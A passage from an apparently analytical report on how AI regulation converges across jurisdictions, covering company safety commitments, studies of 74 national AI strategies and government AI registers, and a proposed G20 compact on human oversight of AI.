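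Companies' voluntary frameworks best explain the duties that all nine documents share. The Seoul commitments came before the EU code and all three state laws, and companies could more easily accept a legal duty to do what they had already promised. But companies made those promises at a government summit, when the EU had nearly finished its Act, so the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them to do so. The voluntary frameworks are a weaker explanation for incident reporting, which is common in the laws but not in the companies' commitments.

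Copying still best explains the exact numbers and definitions, but most of the clear copying took place between US states, not across the Atlantic.

### Convergence in national strategies and public registers

Two 2026 studies looked for convergence across many more countries, though neither studied frontier-safety laws. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and found that 95 had a national AI strategy. They read 74 strategies that were publicly available in English, drew up a list of goals, approaches and principles, and recorded which ones each strategy included.

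| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| Focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 | Under 41% |

Governments agree most on the parts of AI policy that commit them to little. Almost any country can promise ethical AI in a strategy, but a law must define violations and give someone the power to punish them. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence" and warn that ethical language without specific commitments could erode public trust.

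The study shows what the strategies have in common better than it shows that they grew more alike. Faveri and Bhasin counted how often each element appeared each year, but governments published 18 of the strategies in 2019 and only three in 2017, so an element could appear more often just because there were more strategies. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that the causes of convergence remain underexplored.

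They also compared national strategies with those of three regional groups. Of the three, the African Union's strategy was the closest match to its members' strategies, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used it as a guide. EU members agreed with the Commission on regulation and economic goals but put less emphasis on diversity and inclusion. The African Union can't impose its strategy the way the EU can impose a regulation, so the close match suggests that a voluntary template can influence national strategies. Or governments may have written their existing priorities into the regional document.

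Das and Guha examined public registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use. They gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries and compared the registers on 23 types of information, such as a system's purpose or its risks. They scored each pair of registers by dividing the number of types that both included by the number that at least one included. A score of 1 would mean that both registers included the same types.

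Pairs of registers that governments launched within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs. Spread through a common template could make registers launched close together more alike, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The registers also did not form clear regional groups, although the most similar pair was Chile's and Colombia's.

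This result doesn't rule out borrowing. The study had only 120 pairs, many of which shared a register, so it could have missed a modest effect. A government might also copy a register that is ten years old. The study does show that countries can adopt the same policy without adopting the same content. Every register named the system and the organization responsible for it, but only two covered risks, and only the US one covered how to appeal.

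### Spreading principles by agreement

Governments can also agree on common rules before they write their own laws, but international AI summits have been moving away from safety, according to CSIS. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the 2025 summit in Paris was called an "Action" summit and the 2026 summit in India an "Impact" summit, with more attention to investment and adoption.

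The summer's incidents revived interest in an international agreement. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk, the EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that Democratic gains in the US midterm elections will help. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

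On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

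The compact would spread principles first and leave governments to turn them into duties. It could reach countries that would never copy a Californian or European law, because their leaders could present the result as their own policy. Companies could also face similar expectations in many markets. But the G20 works by consensus, so the US or China could block or weaken the text, and the EU has so far failed to win President Trump's support for a global pact.

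Agreement on principles may also hide large differences. A country could satisfy "independent checks" with an annual audit, as in Illinois, or with an evaluation that developers can sometimes skip, as in the EU code. Disclosure could mean telling the public or, as in South Korea, reporting to a ministry. In their national strategies, governments already agree on ethical AI but disagree about what to require. The compact would align laws more closely if it defined an incident and set a reporting deadline, but those details would make it harder to negotiate.

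Britain may sign an international agreement on AI regulation before it has a law to carry it out. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order avoids committing Britain to rules that other countries reject, but Britain will have no law of its own to offer as a model when it asks them to accept the principles.
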